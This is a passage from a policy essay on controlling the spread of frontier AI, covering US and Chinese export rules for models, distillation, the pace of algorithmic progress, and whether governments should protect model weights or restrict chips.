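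On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos. It then withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored international access to Fable on 1 July.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting someone use a model probably does not release its technology, because the user sees only the model's answers. Official opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 likewise did not treat remote use of software as an export. But the essay says that an employee's access to the weights probably does count as a release.

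The government could reply that a customer can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from compiled software, which an engineer can sometimes do with great effort. The deemed export rule does not cover compiled software, so the possibility of copying is a weak reason for it to cover access to a model.

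Some of a model's answers might need an export licence even if access to the model does not. A commentary in Just Security argues that export law applies to controlled information whether a person or an AI model produced it. If so, a provider could need a licence when its model gives a foreign user unpublished details of how to make a controlled machine tool. This rule would be much narrower than a control on the whole model, but the provider would have to recognise such an answer before sending it.

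### China's draft and the position in December 2026

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The prohibited technologies include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work.

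According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology. It does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, a kind of access that the United States briefly tried to license in June. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Because the exemption covers only what is already public, the government might still be able to hold back the release of a new model.

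In early December 2026 the Chinese list was still a draft, though EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October. The United States had no dedicated control on model weights and focused on chips. Since 19 November it has required a licence for advanced chips meant for data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

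American officials had also considered restricting Chinese open models, accusing their developers of distilling American ones. The treasury secretary said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions.

### How long know-how protects a laboratory

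A rival with good staff can sometimes reproduce a secret method in months. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its training details secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later and published its method. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs, so R1 may not have been entirely independent work.

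Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests that the British and American governments ran on Kimi K3 in July 2026:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | About 20 |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers turned off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The gap is still substantial, but it could reflect a shortage of chips as much as of know-how.

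Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, lets a follower gain some of the original model's skill without its weights, documents or staff. Nuclear technology has no equivalent, since a country can't learn to enrich uranium by buying enriched uranium. But a follower using distillation still needs a capable model of its own to train, and it learns little from the answers about how the developer trained the original. Distillation therefore probably helps a laboratory catch up more than it helps one take the lead.

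Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a rival that learned the new methods could take a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today and train it in two years with about 3 × 10^24, one thirty-sixth as many. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the saving is much larger for developers who are catching up. A commenter objected that this result depended on a few unusually inefficient models.

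Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much of the progress came from published work. They trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year, far below Epoch's estimate of six a year.

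The difference might come from secret methods, from improvements that work best in large models, or from later stages of training that the experiment left out. Patel and Han's result also suggests that a control on algorithms would miss much of what matters unless it covered data too.

When METR, an independent AI evaluation group, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the information could accelerate other developers. Anthropic has commercial reasons to be cautious, but it evidently thinks rivals could learn something useful from a written report. If it is right, its lead depends less on tacit knowledge than weapon design does.

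This evidence suggests that know-how alone might protect a leading laboratory for months, but probably not for many years. However, the evidence comes from rivals that already had skilled staff and plenty of chips. A country with neither would gain much less from a leaked method.

### Controlling weights, chips or neither

The case for protecting weights is that anyone who steals them avoids the cost of training. Weights are also easier to guard than centrifuge designs in one respect, because an engineer like Khan can remember part of a design but nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. A company can keep the weights on a few well-protected machines, limit who may copy them and watch for unusually large transfers. Algorithms are harder to guard because an employee may be able to explain a valuable one in a short conversation.

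*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends securing algorithms and data too, and treats limits on the spread of capable models as a second line of defence. It assumes that governments have agreed to restrict some research. No such agreement exists, so for now these measures would mainly protect one company or country from its rivals.

Others would focus on hardware, because chips are physical objects that few countries can make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes AI counterparts to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors, centred on chip controls. It notes that these controls depend on cooperation from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with preparation, the main problems of inspecting AI hardware would be ones that governments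 managed in nuclear arms control. Woodward and Rogoyski warn about controlling software, citing American controls on encryption, which failed in the 1990s as the knowledge spread through papers and open-source programs.

Chip controls become weaker as algorithms improve, because a rival needs fewer chips for the same result. They are even weaker against someone who steals a model's weights, because running a model like Kimi K3 takes only about 20 chips, far below the threshold in the November rule. But Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage of chips may also slow the discovery of new algorithms. Hardware controls therefore make most sense against a rival that wants to train leading models itself.

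Critics of both kinds of control argue that other countries will respond by building their own technology. Another Lawfare commentary calls it a fallacy that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead. Woodward and Rogoyski point to satellite navigation, where Europe, Russia and China all paid for their own systems because Washington could switch off GPS. After the June 2026 order, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Cutting off access can also take defensive tools away from allies whose computers are under attack.

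Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes an export ban on open models but would require developers to reduce the risks of their models to an acceptable level.

The objections are strongest against cutting off ordinary foreign customers, as the United States did in June, because those customers then have a strong reason to look for another supplier. The objections are much weaker against protecting unpublished weights from theft, because such protection takes nothing away from customers and does not require the government to decide which countries to trust.
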